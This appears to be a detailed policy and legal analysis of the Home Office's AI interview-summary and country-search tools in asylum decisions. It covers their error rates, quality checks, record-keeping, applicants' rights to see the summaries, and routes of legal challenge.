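In March 2026 Norris repeated the government's claim that ACS saves 23 minutes, and in April Norris cited the duty to read all the evidence. The two statements seem to conflict. Illingworth connects them by pointing out that the time saved was time spent reading the transcript. In his view, ACS saves that time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record.

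On this reading, the department cannot have both the full time saving and the full safeguard. A caseworker who took 72 minutes to read 54 pages and now takes 49 minutes must be skipping or skimming some of them. She may read the summary and the passages it mentions, then skim the rest.

A more charitable explanation is that she still reads every page, but faster. With the summary, she spends 49 minutes on 54 pages, or about 54 seconds a page, compared with 80 seconds without it. That is fast for a page of questions and answers, but possible. She may also have read the full transcript once and used the summary instead of reading it again, which would save time without leaving any evidence unread. If she conducted the interview herself, she has even less need to read slowly.

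Caseworkers may have spent some of the 23 minutes making notes, which they often do as they read a transcript and which a ready-made summary saves them from doing. Open Rights Group's *How AI in asylum decision-making drives failure and cost* argues that officers put their thoughts in order by writing a summary, so that they can be confident in their decisions. If that is right, a caseworker could read all 54 pages and still understand the claim less well than a colleague who summarised it herself.

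The published data don't show which account is right, because the Home Office gave a single average that did not separate first readings from later ones, or interviewers from people who had inherited the file. The kinder account probably fits an interviewer returning to her own case after a month, and Illingworth's probably fits someone new to the file with a decision due that afternoon.

A simple test could largely settle whether caseworkers who use the summary still read the transcript properly. Some caseworkers would review a transcript with the summary and others without it, and a tester would then ask both groups ten factual questions about things the summary had left out. If the summary users answered as well as the others, they had read the transcript properly and the time saving would be harmless. If the comparison group got eight right and the summary users got five, that would indicate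 that some of the 23 minutes had been saved by reading the transcript less carefully.

The time saved in the pilot has not yet led to faster decisions overall. An Open Rights Group analysis, reported by the Electronic Immigration Network, found that the monthly number of first decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same months of 2025, and that the average time between the substantive interview and the decision had risen by 29%. These figures do not show that ACS slows decisions, because the queue had also shrunk, caseworkers kept leaving, and the remaining claims may have been harder. Saving 23 minutes would also barely shorten the wait, since nobody is working on the file for most of that time. But the figures are a reason not to assume that applicants have already benefited from the pilot's time saving.

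### What a Calibre score covers

Calibre is the Home Office system in which assessors record the quality of asylum interviews and decisions. It was the measure of quality in the pilots, and ministers now cite the same quality checks as a safeguard. Each decision gets one of four scores, and the target is for at least 75% to get QS1 or QS2, the two best. A decision scored QS3 has significant errors, and one scored QS4 has errors serious enough to fail it.

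An assessor with the decision letter and the file can see that a caseworker refusing a claim ignored a medical report, applied the wrong legal test or relied on an out-of-date country note. She does not check the ACS summary. Illingworth reports that the mandatory monthly check does not cover it, and that Norris's successor, Anna Turley, confirmed this in August. The assessor would therefore find the bus driver's phone call only if she read the transcript herself as far as page 41. She would then correctly record that the caseworker had overlooked evidence, but nobody might learn that the summary had left it out. For the same reason, the fact that no assessor in the pilot attributed a poor decision to the tool is weak evidence that the tool caused none.

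Routine sampling would also find too few such cases to reveal a pattern. Suppose 100 of 10,000 refusals rest on an omission like the bus driver's. A 2% sample would contain 200 refusals, including, on average, two of those 100. If assessors notice half of the omissions they see, they will find one on average, and a single overlooked phone call looks like one caseworker's carelessness.

The scores are also noisy. Tuckett's inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions in the main adult units reached QS1 or QS2 in the year to October 2025. The Home Office put the figure at 62% for the same period, and nobody could reconcile the two. Lenegan cites a National Audit Office finding that 42% of sampled decisions had significant or fail errors, which would imply a figure of 58% for a period five months earlier. If two counts of the same year's decisions differ by 8 points, a 5-point fall caused by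 a new tool could easily go unnoticed.

Assessors' mistakes also make real differences look smaller. If they score one in five good decisions as poor and one in five poor decisions as good, a true gap of 10 points between two groups will appear as a gap of about 6. This error rate is hypothetical but plausible, since only 38% of the specialists' own decision assessments and 45% of their interview assessments passed checks.

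In August and September 2025, a central team closely reviewed a sample of 47 out of 348 grants. It found that 37 of them (79%) contained too little evidence to support a decision and were therefore likely to be wrong. Tuckett calls this a limited exercise, and the grants may not have been typical. Still, it suggests that close review finds faults that are missed in routine scoring. It is also a reason to look for errors among grants as well as refusals, since a summary that leaves out a contradiction in the applicant's account could lead to a poor grant as easily as a missing phone call leads to a poor refusal.

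How thoroughly the department checks decisions depends on how much it wants to know about their quality. When the borders inspectorate examined asylum casework in 2023, it found that the department had set aside routine quality checks to clear the queue. Withdrawn claims made up 22% of all outcomes since June 2022, and only one of them had undergone formal quality assurance. In July 2025, an internal assurance team rated the units' own quality checks "limited" and later raised the rating to "moderate". Its assessment did not consider the units' quality scores.

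Comparing scores from before and after ACS went live in April 2026 will also be difficult because the published measure has changed and may change again. In February, Norris said the department had delayed its 2024/25 quality data while it reviewed the methodology and thresholds for publication. It has since resumed publication. The newsletter post *A quick one from me on the stats* explains that earlier releases gave a single figure, 52% for 2023/24, and that the new release is the first to use a measurement method dating from October 2022. Tuckett also learned of a plan to describe QS3 and QS4 decisions in public as "correct decisions with errors". If the department adopts that label, the published share of correct decisions could rise steeply while caseworkers go on making the same mistakes, and a minister could sincerely credit the new tools for the improvement.

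Appeal results would be a check from outside the department, but they cover only refusals and come late. If an ACS omission causes a refusal in May 2026, the case may not reach a judge until well into 2027.

### The live checks of 2026

The best evidence on ACS comes from checks that the Home Office did not announce. Illingworth describes figures that the Home Office released through WhatDoTheyKnow, a freedom of information website. Between April and July 2026, specialists checked 203 summaries from the live system. Of these, 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed.

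That leaves 19 summaries in neither group. Specialists send a summary to a second review if it fails or if they flag it for another reason, so the 19 were probably flagged. If so, 64 summaries were due for a second review. The figures cover 56 of them, of which 30 failed. The other eight had presumably not had a second review yet.

Illingworth divides the 30 failures by the 56 summaries at the second stage and gets "more than half". Open Rights Group, as the Electronic Immigration Network reports, divides the same 30 by all 203 summaries and gets 15%, while noting that the procedure for failing a summary is unclear. The 15% is more useful because somebody had already doubted most of the summaries at the second stage. If the second review is final, the confirmed failure rate is between 15% and 19%, depending on the outcome of the eight outstanding summaries. If the first review is final, the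 rate is 22%.

All of these are well above the 9% in the pilot. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference if the pilot produced about as many summaries as the 334 cases its users logged. The live system receives transcripts from every unit, not just two that happened to be available, and the model or the prompt may have changed since the pilot. The specialists may also have marked more strictly.

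The specialists marked more leniently than the pilot did in one respect. Their form has five criteria, but only two can fail a summary. A summary fails if specialists judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for consistency with the transcript. They also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone does not fail a summary. The pilot's 9%, by contrast, explicitly included summaries with missing information.

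The bus driver's summary would probably pass this test, because everything it says about the moneylender is accurate and it orients the caseworker quickly, although in the wrong direction. A specialist could still decide that a summary that omits the policeman is no use for orientation, so the 45 failures may include some serious omissions. But the published criteria don't require specialists to count an omission against a summary's usefulness. The department already has the relevance scores, and publishing them would show how often ACS leaves out the facts that matter most.

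Open Rights Group criticises the number of checks, calculating that specialists looked at just 0.3% of the summaries produced. That figure is probably too low. Nobody outside the department knows how many summaries ACS produced, and the calculation uses the number of cases handled, which averaged 17,515 a month, or about 70,000 over four months. The 203 summaries checked are 0.3% of that total. But 70,000 is more than the entire queue for first decisions, so ACS probably produced far fewer summaries. If it produced 20,000, specialists checked 1% of them.

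Coverage, the share of summaries checked, has little effect on the estimate of how often ACS fails. A random sample of 203 would put the first-stage failure rate between about 17% and 28% whether it came from 20,000 summaries or 70,000. How the specialists chose the 203 matters more, and the department has not explained this. If they picked summaries that looked odd, the true rate is lower than the sample's rate; if they picked short and simple interviews, it is higher. But coverage matters for applicants, because a check on one summary in a hundred protects only one applicant in a hundred. At a failure rate of 15%, even 20,000 summaries would include about 3,000 faulty ones.

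How many of these faults led to a wrong decision depends on the over-reliance rate, which nobody has measured. The live checks measure only how often the tool fails. If caseworkers notice every fault that matters, a failure rate of 22% only adds expense and inconvenience. If they notice half, the summary misleads them in 11% of claims.

The only hint of what caseworkers notice comes from the feedback inbox, which received seven reports about ACS in four months. Illingworth rightly cautions that voluntary channels always under-report. A caseworker who finds a wrong date will usually just use the right one. Seven reports are therefore compatible with caseworkers correcting thousands of errors without reporting them, or seeing almost none.

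The department could get a first estimate of the over-reliance rate from material it already holds. Its specialists know which summaries failed, and caseworkers will by now have written decisions on many of those claims. Someone could compare each decision letter with the transcript and check whether the error in the summary appears in the reasons. If it did in 15 out of 45, the estimate would be 33%, with a range of about 20% to 50%. This estimate would be imprecise and would miss the omissions that specialists had let through. The check would take one person a few weeks, and the department could withdraw any refusal found to rest on a faulty summary before the applicant had to argue the point to a judge.

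## Recording the tool's use and telling the applicant

Nobody can compare a failed summary with the decision letter unless the office kept the summary the caseworker saw. Running the tool again may not reproduce it, because a language model can produce different text from the same transcript. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), the full text of Open Rights Group's legal opinion, quotes British government guidance warning civil servants that these tools may answer the same question differently each time.

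### What has to be on file

To judge whether a person made the decision, an inspector has to reconstruct what the caseworker saw and what she did with it. For an interview summary, the file needs the exact text she saw, the version of the model and prompt that produced it, and a list of the documents the model was given. For a search for country information, it also needs the question she typed. The file should also show which documents she opened, what she changed and why.

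The legal opinion calls for an audit trail of each step, so that someone can check that the caseworker did not set the transcript aside. Canada's impact questionnaire asks departments whether their audit trail will identify the system version used for each decision and whether they will log overrides.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for asylum, because a refused applicant can wait a year for a tribunal hearing, and an office that kept the logs for only six months would have deleted them by then. Asylum offices should keep the logs for as long as they keep the case file.

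The department may not hold all of this material. ACS runs on Microsoft's platform, and according to Open Rights Group its data is stored in Amazon's cloud. The contracts therefore need to give the department a right to the logs, including those for model versions the supplier has since retired.

A log of opened pages can show that a caseworker almost certainly didn't read a page, but it can't prove that she read one, because she may only have scrolled past it. If managers rank staff by reading time, caseworkers will learn to leave the transcript open when they aren't reading it or to hurry through it, depending on whether managers prefer long or short times. An office that wants a reliable log should let quality reviewers use it and keep it out of individual targets.

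### A specimen record

In this hypothetical record for the bus driver's claim, the office sends applicants the summary before it decides their claims. The Home Office does not do this.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Tool | Interview summary; model version 3.2; prompt 14 |
| Input | Transcript of 2 March, 54 pages. Not included: his union branch's letter of 5 March |
| Output as shown | One page, saved on 4 March. The people he fears: a moneylender and his men |
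| Sent to applicant | 6 March, with the transcript and a translation of the summary |
| Opened by caseworker | 11 March: the summary at 10:05; the transcript from 10:09 to 10:41, pages 1 to 33 and 50 to 54 |
| Country search | Question: "Do police protect victims of moneylenders?" Answer saved; country note opened at the section on organised crime |
| First draft | Refusal, 11 March, kept on file |
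| Applicant's reply | 13 March: the summary leaves out the police officer's call on page 41 |
| Correction | 16 March: caseworker reads pages 34 to 49 and adds the call. Reason: "Second source of danger; possible political opinion" |
| Further steps | New search on police treatment of trade unionists; short further interview on 24 March |
| Decision | Grant, 31 March, with the caseworker's name and reasons |
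| Error report | Omission reported to the team that maintains the tool, 16 March |

Up to 11 March, this looks like a respectable human review. A named official opened the transcript and the country note and drafted her own reasons. A careful inspector would see that the official had skipped 16 pages. But if the official had scrolled through them, the inspector would see no gap, and the applicant's reply would be the only sign that anything was wrong.

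Keeping the first draft also matters, because it lets a reviewer see that the missing call changed both the country search and the result. Otherwise the file would contain a well-reasoned grant and no record of how close the claim came to refusal. Software can fill in most of the other entries, so the caseworker would only have to write the correction and a line of explanation.

### Why the applicant should see the summary

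The bus driver remembers that a police officer threatened him, so he could notice that the summary omits the threat without reading page 41 of the transcript. Anyone else would have to read the transcript to find the omission, and few people have a reason to do so once the summary exists. The Home Office itself checks few summaries. The applicant may also notice mistakes that appear in both the summary and the transcript, which comparing the two would miss. Only the 16-year-old girl, or someone who speaks her language, would know that the "uncle" in both documents was not a relative.

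The legal opinion counts such a check by applicants or their advisers as a missing safeguard. It adds that disclosure would let outsiders assess the tools' accuracy.

Sending applicants a summary in English would not achieve this, because many can't read it and those without a lawyer may not know which omissions matter in law. The office would have to translate the summary or have an interpreter read it out. It should not treat silence as confirmation, since a caseworker could later use that silence to reject a correction. Some applicants would also use the opportunity to add to their account. A reference to the transcript distinguishes corrections from new evidence fairly well. The phone call is on page 41, so pointing it out is a correction, but an arrest that appears nowhere in the transcript is new evidence, and the caseworker should assess it as such.

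Applicants are less able to challenge the output of APS, the country search, because few know what the country notes contain. But a lawyer who saw the caseworker's question and the tool's answer could point out that the caseworker had asked only about moneylenders.

### Rights to notice, access and correction

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require an organisation to tell people why it is processing their data. Article 13 covers data collected from the person, such as in an interview, and Article 14 covers data from elsewhere, such as another agency's database. Under both, the organisation must also explain the logic involved when a decision is solely automated. If a tool only assists, an authority can argue that it only has to say that it uses interviews to decide claims, without mentioning software.

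Lawyers for Open Rights Group argue that the Home Office breaches data protection law if it doesn't tell applicants that it will use ACS. The general principle that processing must be transparent supports their view, but Article 13 does not clearly require an organisation to name its tools.

Their argument about access is stronger. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their personal data. In *YS* (2014), a case about Dutch residence permits, including one for asylum, the CJEU considered internal minutes in which officials gave reasons for their draft decisions. It held that the facts about the applicant in a minute were personal data but the official's legal analysis was not, partly because an applicant cannot check legal analysis for accuracy and have it corrected. An interview summary consists almost entirely of facts about the applicant, which he can check.

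The answer to an access request may still come too late. The organisation has a month to reply, and up to two more if the request is complex, while a refused applicant in Britain has 14 days to appeal. The summary might arrive before the hearing, but not in time for the lawyer drafting the grounds of appeal. An applicant who doesn't know that a summary exists has no particular reason to ask for it before the refusal.

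Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected. It also lets them have incomplete data completed, for instance by adding a statement, taking into account what the data is for. The second right fits the bus driver's problem, because the summary's purpose is to tell a caseworker what the claim is about, and a summary that omits the more dangerous of two threats fails at that purpose. An authority could reply that every summary is incomplete and that the transcript supplies the rest, but that reply would work only for a minor detail.

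In Britain, an exception in Schedule 2 to the Data Protection Act 2018 lets the Home Office withhold notice and access, among other rights, to the extent that granting them would be likely to prejudice effective immigration control. The department has to weigh this case by case, a requirement ministers added after losing in court. The exception doesn't cover the right to correction, but applicants can't use that right on a text they haven't seen.

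According to the legal opinion, there is no foreseeable way the exemption could apply to ACS, and an example is indeed hard to think of. The applicant already receives an audio recording of everything he said, so a summary of his own account would rarely tell him anything that could help him evade immigration control.

### The right to an explanation

The leading judgment on explanations is about a mobile phone contract for ten euros a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, known as CK, because an automated credit check suggested that she could not afford it. She asked the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, how it had assessed her.

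In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the CJEU held that a credit agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied, clearly enough for the woman it had assessed to understand which of her data it had used and how. A complex formula would not be enough, but the agency could, for example, tell her how far a change in her data would have altered the result. If the agency claimed that part of the explanation was a trade secret, it had to show that part to the regulator or the court, which would weigh her interest in the information against the agency's interest in secrecy.

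This right applies to automated decisions, so it would help an applicant who was sent to a fast procedure because of a priority score. He could learn, for example, that his nationality lowered the score by 20 points and that a different travel route would have made no difference. The right would help the bus driver much less, because a caseworker wrote his refusal and an explanation of how language models choose words would not reveal the missing phone call.

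Two articles of the AI Act apply more widely because they cover tools that assist a human. Article 26(11) requires deployers to inform people when a high-risk system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. Article 86 entitles a person to a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision is based on the system's output and significantly affects the person in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

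Both articles apply only to tools classified as high-risk, and the rules for high-risk asylum tools don't begin until December 2027. If the Commission keeps its draft exemption for neutral summaries, authorities in the EU would have to tell an applicant that software had analysed his dialect, but not that software had summarised his interview. An explanation under Article 86 would also be only as reliable as the record of how the tool was used. A caseworker who believes the summary had no influence will describe its role as minor, and without a log nobody can tell whether she is right.

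### What the public can look up

Canada publishes the most about individual systems. Under its Directive, a department must complete an impact assessment before it starts using a system, and must publish the results. These include the impact level and the department's answers to questions about human override, audit trails and data. The department answers these questions itself, but Das and colleagues could criticise the visa triage assessment only because it was public.

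Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template in which public bodies describe a tool, its purpose and the role of the people who use it. Central departments must complete a record for each tool in scope, subject to exemptions, and the government publishes the records online. In February 2026, according to the legal opinion, the only Home Office tool with a published record was one that sorts visitor visa applications by likely complexity. In October, Open Rights Group reported that ACS and APS were still missing. The Home Office had refused a freedom of information request asking whether it would add them, because answering this and the requester's other questions would take too much work.

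The public will be able to search the EU's register of high-risk AI systems, but not its entries for asylum systems. Article 49(4) of the AI Act puts high-risk systems for migration, asylum and border control in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. The entries in that section are also shorter. Public bodies using other high-risk systems must include summaries of their impact assessments, but an asylum authority need not. An applicant's lawyer therefore can't use the register to find out that a tool exists, and will depend on the notice under Article 26(11).

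A register helps an applicant because a lawyer who finds a tool listed there knows to ask for its output. The register cannot show what the tool did in an individual claim.

### The dispute in Britain

The Home Office did not tell applicants about ACS during the pilot, and said in response to a freedom of information request that it would not tell them after the rollout either. Its reason, reproduced in the legal opinion, was that the tool is an additional aid and caseworkers must still review the full transcript. In April 2026, Norris added that the department does not give claimants details of its processes or tools, and that introducing AI had not changed this.

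The department has a point about consistency, since it doesn't send applicants the notes a caseworker makes while reading, and those may also be wrong. But a caseworker who writes her own notes has read the transcript, whereas one who receives a summary may not have. The department's reason for not telling applicants therefore depends on caseworkers reading the transcript properly, which it has not shown.

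In the legal opinion, three barristers argue that fairness at common law entitles applicants to know that the department is using AI on their claim and how, and to receive the output. They consider the department's current practice of not telling applicants likely to be unlawful. Their opinion, which a campaign group commissioned, is not a court ruling.

Under the government's AI Playbook, departments should be open with the public about where and how they use AI in official duties. Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office confirmed it had not followed the Playbook's principles, and referred to the pilots to explain why. The pilots took place in 2024, before the Playbook was published in February 2025, but APS reached every unit months after publication and ACS more than a year after.

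The department has been almost as reluctant to release documents about the tools. Norris told Parliament that it completed a data protection impact assessment and an equality impact assessment for each tool before the pilots. In July 2025 it declined to publish them because the tools were at an early stage. The following April, a week before ACS went live, Mike Tapp, a junior Home Office minister, said that it intended to publish updated equality assessments in due course, but had not confirmed whether it would publish the data protection ones. By October, Open Rights Group had obtained the data protection assessments only in redacted form.

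The government can publish data protection impact assessments. *Digital status, right to work* (2025) is a full assessment of the online checks that employers make on migrants' right to work, and the government published it on its website with officials' names blacked out. Asylum tools may raise more sensitive questions, but that would justify removing particular passages and explaining why.

The Home Office cited cyber security and the risk of abuse as reasons for withholding the ACS prompt. The legal opinion describes this as hard to understand, which is a little too dismissive. Someone who knew the prompt could coach applicants to use phrases that the model would pick up or might mistake for instructions. The department could meet this concern by publishing the prompt's headings and the kinds of fact it covers, and showing the exact wording to an independent inspector.

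Other requests produced little information. In October 2025, Open Rights Group asked for technical specifications, internal guidance and operating procedures. The department replied four months later, after a complaint to the ICO, which also oversees freedom of information, that the training data was proprietary to the companies that had created it. In other areas of immigration control, the department has often withheld information on national security grounds, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Report warns use of AI in immigration system*.

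The ICO has upheld some of these refusals. In the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a decision of 8 June, the Commissioner held that the department could withhold information about how it evaluated the asylum pilots, under the exemptions for the formulation of government policy and for information supplied in confidence. Six months earlier, in the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2025), the Commissioner had also allowed it to withhold the impact assessments for a facial matching project under the policy exemption.

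It seems odd to describe the policy as still being formulated when both asylum tools were in daily use by 8 June. This is probably because the Commissioner normally judges a refusal by the circumstances when the department gave it, which in this case was probably before ACS went live. If so, the department would find it harder to use the same exemption against a new request, but it could still rely on confidentiality, which does not lapse when a pilot ends. SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* describes a tribunal that was less deferential about secrecy over generative AI at the tax authority, HMRC. HMRC had refused even to confirm whether it held the papers that a taxpayer wanted.

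## Enforcing the requirement

Suppose a caseworker refuses the bus driver's claim after working from the summary that left out the police officer's phone call. The driver can appeal, ask a court to review how the Home Office reached the decision, or complain to the data protection regulator. An inspector can also examine the tool without waiting for a complaint. None of these routes was set up to check whether a human really made the decision, and the driver can't complain about the summary because he doesn't know the caseworker used one.

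### Appeals correct the result

Most people refused asylum in Britain can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal. They have to show that removing them would breach the Refugee Convention, the rules on humanitarian protection or their human rights. They could also argue that the decision was "not in accordance with the law" until the Immigration Act 2014 removed that ground. A caseworker's failure to read the transcript is therefore no longer enough to win an appeal.

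The judge considers the claim afresh. The bus driver describes the phone call and his lawyer points to page 41. The judge believes him and allows the appeal. She has no reason to ask why the caseworker missed this evidence. Her ruling is about the danger he faces, so the Home Office learns nothing from it about its software.

Suppose omissions in summaries cause 100 wrong refusals and 80 of the applicants appeal. The Home Office concedes 30 cases before a hearing, and judges allow 30 appeals and dismiss 20. In the end, 60 of the 100 people get protection and 40 do not, and there may be no published finding about the summaries. Appeals also don't reveal errors that favour the applicant, because nobody appeals against a wrong grant.

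The Home Office is better placed than the judge to trace an error to the tool, because it holds the summary. Its Pre Appeals Review Unit re-examines a limited number of refusals before the hearing. According to Tuckett, 74% of the refusals the unit withdrew in 2024 were wrong or partly flawed. The unit's reviewers could check whether each flaw was already in the summary. The *Current inspections* page of Tuckett's inspectorate, ICIBI, shows that he has begun inspecting the pre-appeal process. His inspectors could ask whether anyone makes this check.

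An appeal sometimes exposes the use of AI. RIA Novosti's *СМИ* (2026), a Russian state news agency's summary of a Guardian report, describes a Moroccan woman who fled a violent forced marriage and came to Britain with her child. The Home Office refused her asylum claim, citing a country note that supposedly showed she would be safe in Morocco. The appeal judge could not find the note, and the department's own country information team could not confirm that it had ever existed. The judge thought the refusal showed signs of AI use. According to Said A.'s *Londen weigert asiel Marokkaanse vrouw op basis van spookrapport*, the woman fears that her husband will kill her.

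These reports don't show which program, if any, invented the note. An invented reference is also unusually easy to expose, because anyone can look for the document, whereas the bus driver's refusal would cite only real documents.

The judge may also be using AI. Eastern Eye reports that immigration judges must deliver decisions within two weeks of a hearing and may ask Copilot to compare a draft with summaries of the evidence and submissions and point out omissions. This could remind a judge of an argument she had forgotten. But if Copilot also wrote the summaries and left out a fact, the comparison will not show that the draft omits it.

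The main weakness of appeals is delay. More than 90,000 asylum appeals were waiting at the end of June 2026. Eastern Eye reports 104,400, but that figure may include other immigration appeals. An appeal took 58 weeks on average, according to an Electronic Immigration Network (EIN) article on a March 2026 study of the tribunals, so the bus driver could wait more than a year for a judge to hear about a phone call that his caseworker could have found in minutes.

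If the Home Office certifies a new claim as clearly unfounded, the applicant has no right of appeal. A faulty summary is most dangerous in these cases, because the caseworker's reading of the transcript may be the last full examination of the claim before removal.

### Judicial review of one refusal

People with no right of appeal can apply for judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully. Those who can still appeal normally have to do that instead. The court doesn't normally decide whether the applicant is a refugee. In England, the applicant needs the court's permission and must apply promptly, and within three months at most. If the applicant wins, the court can quash the refusal and the Home Office decides again, but it may refuse again. The court must usually leave the refusal in place if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without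 the error.

In *Haghshenas* (2023 FC 464), a Canadian court considered whether the use of software matters when an officer makes the final decision. An officer had refused a work permit to an Iranian man who wanted to run a business in Canada, because the officer doubted that he would leave when the permit expired. The man questioned the reliability of Chinook, the spreadsheet tool that condenses applications. Justice Brown accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, but held that this was irrelevant because an officer had made the decision. He held that the court had to consider whether the decision was reasonable and the procedure fair, and he dismissed the case.

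This does not convincingly describe how people use software. If Chinook leaves out the applicant's business plan, the officer may never consider it, even though the officer makes the decision. In SCHUFA, the European credit-scoring case, the judges took the opposite approach and asked how strongly the later decision drew on the software's output.

Justice Brown's approach is easier to defend, however, as a way of deciding individual cases. A decision's reasonableness depends on how the official dealt with the important evidence, not on whether a computer sorted the papers. An applicant in Canada should therefore complain that the officer overlooked evidence, and mention the software only to explain why. The bus driver could do well under this approach, since the transcript includes the phone call and the refusal doesn't mention it.

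An applicant whose caseworker only skimmed the evidence would have more trouble proving it. Suppose the refusal letter mentions the phone call in one sentence, copied from a better summary, and dismisses it. The record then suggests that the caseworker considered the call. To prove otherwise, the applicant would need the summary and the log of which pages the caseworker opened, and applicants in Britain have neither.

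### Challenges to a whole system

Campaigners and groups of claimants can instead challenge how an authority uses a tool across all its cases. They don't have to show what any one official was thinking, but they do have to identify a feature that all the cases share.

From 2015, the Home Office's visa streaming tool gave visa applicants a red, amber or green rating, based partly on nationality. Officers still decided every application, but they scrutinised those rated red more closely. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and the legal campaign group Foxglove sought judicial review. They argued that the tool discriminated by race and reinforced its own results, because refusals of people from a given country would make later applicants from there look riskier.

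The case never reached judgment. Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* reports only that the Home Office scrapped the tool in 2020 after the legal challenge. The department promised to redesign the process but did not accept that the tool had been unlawful. The claimants quickly got what they most wanted, but people challenging later tools had no ruling to rely on. By 2026 the Home Office was again using software to sort visitor visa applications, this time by likely complexity.

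In Germany, an Afghan asylum applicant successfully sued the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees for reading data from her phone. The Office routinely made applicants without valid passports hand over and unlock their phones when they registered. Software extracted the data and produced a report, which stayed locked until a lawyer in the Office approved its use. In February 2023, the Federal Administrative Court held that the Office had acted unlawfully by reading her phone at registration without first considering whether less intrusive means could establish her identity and nationality. The lawyer's later approval did not make the procedure lawful, because the Office had already intruded on her privacy. The ruling also mattered for other applicants, because the Office followed the same routine with them.

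Australia's Robodebt scheme is the most expensive example of a government removing human checks. The welfare agency compared benefit records with annual income figures from the tax office. Officers had previously investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year. From 2016, software divided the annual income evenly across 26 fortnights and sent letters, eventually about 20,000 a week. The agency issued debts to people who couldn't disprove the result.

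For example, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The software records A$1,000 of income for each fortnight she was out of work, and the agency demands money back.

Deanna Amato challenged a debt of about A$2,750, which the agency later recalculated as A$1.48. In November 2019 the government agreed to court orders declaring her debt invalid, because averaged income alone could not show that she owed anything. A class action followed. According to Federal Court figures, the unlawful debts totalled about A$1.76 billion and were raised against some 433,000 people. The government refunded the money or stopped pursuing it, and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

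The debts were invalid because the agency had no proper evidence for them, so a rule that only restored an official's signature to each letter would not have helped. The officers had protected people by asking for payslips and calling employers.

All three challenges concerned a practice the authority applied in the same way to many people, whether rating them by nationality, reading their phones or averaging their income. Errors in an interview summary vary between claims, so someone challenging Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) would have to show that the way the Home Office uses it creates an unlawful risk across many claims.

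### The legal opinion on the British tools

The legal opinion that Open Rights Group published in March 2026 tries to make this case against ACS and Asylum Policy Search (APS), the country information tool. The barristers who wrote it, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, argue that too little ensures that caseworkers properly consider all the source material. They accept that a caseworker who uses the tools acts lawfully if they also consider that material properly. On what they know of the tools, they don't think caseworkers have handed over their decisions to software or fettered their discretion.

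The barristers begin with Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment without exception. A state may not send anyone to a country where they face a real risk of such treatment, and it must assess the risk independently and rigorously. The barristers argue that using, without enough safeguards, tools that may mislead caseworkers would make the assessment less rigorous than Article 3 requires.

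They count a robust appeals process among the safeguards, which weakens their argument for most applicants. The bus driver can put his case to a judge before the Home Office removes him, and a court would probably consider the refusal and the appeal together. The argument is much stronger for someone whose claim the Home Office has certified as clearly unfounded. It would also be stronger for everyone if the government's planned appeals body proved less thorough than the tribunal.

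The barristers also rely on a principle from the *Tameside* case of 1976, under which a public body must take reasonable steps to obtain the information it needs for a decision. In their view, the Home Office had to measure how often the tools are wrong and find out whether they make decisions worse, whether they discriminate and whether something other than AI would save as much time. They argue that it also had to keep monitoring the tools after the rollout.

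Courts usually let the public body decide how much to investigate, and intervene only if its choice was unreasonable. The Home Office would point to its pilots and later checks. But the pilots were too small to detect a realistic fall in quality, and nobody measured whether caseworkers catch faulty summaries. The barristers wrote before the results of the 2026 live checks became public. Those results help the department by showing that it monitors accuracy, but they also show that it knows summaries fail more often than they did in the pilot. If it continues without finding out how many of these faults reach a decision, a judge may well find that unreasonable.

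The barristers also warn that caseworkers will overlook relevant evidence. They say they can see no clear guidance telling caseworkers to consider all the source material. This is the weakest part of the opinion, because they also quote a Home Office letter referring to "the requirement for the full interview transcript to be reviewed", and ministers have since repeated this requirement. In *R (A)* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that a policy is unlawful if it authorises or approves unlawful conduct. A policy that tells caseworkers to read everything instead directs them to act lawfully.

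A claimant could reply that the department's targets make the instruction unrealistic. Proving this would take evidence from many files, or from caseworkers willing to describe how they work. Judicial review could help the claimant get that evidence, because public bodies owe the court a duty of candour, which means they must explain fully and honestly what they did. The Home Office has resisted freedom of information requests for its prompt and guidance, but it could not resist a judge in the same way.

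In an individual case, a mistake of fact is a more promising argument. An English court can overturn a decision if the official got an established fact wrong, the mistake mattered to the result and the applicant was not responsible for it. The transcript proves that the applicant said the police officer phoned the bus driver, though whether the officer really did may be open to dispute. This argument can succeed only for applicants who have discovered the mistake.

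The opinion claims that fairness entitles applicants to see the summary. The bus driver already knows what he said and receives reasons for the refusal, which could be an objection to this claim, but he couldn't learn from those reasons why they omit the phone call.

Data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, so a summary that gets an applicant's account wrong may breach it even if the caseworker notices the error and decides the asylum claim correctly. The Home Office can answer that the accurate transcript is also on the file and that it takes reasonable steps to correct mistakes. An applicant who wins this argument can obtain a correction and perhaps compensation for distress, but not asylum.

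The equality argument has the best precedent. Public authorities have a duty to consider how their actions affect people of different races and sexes, and other protected groups. South Wales Police used live facial recognition to scan crowds, and officers checked each match before they stopped anyone. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that these checks did not satisfy the equality duty, because the duty concerns how an authority prepares its policy and people also make mistakes when identifying faces. The force had not properly investigated whether the software was less accurate for women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret, but the judges did not accept this as an excuse.

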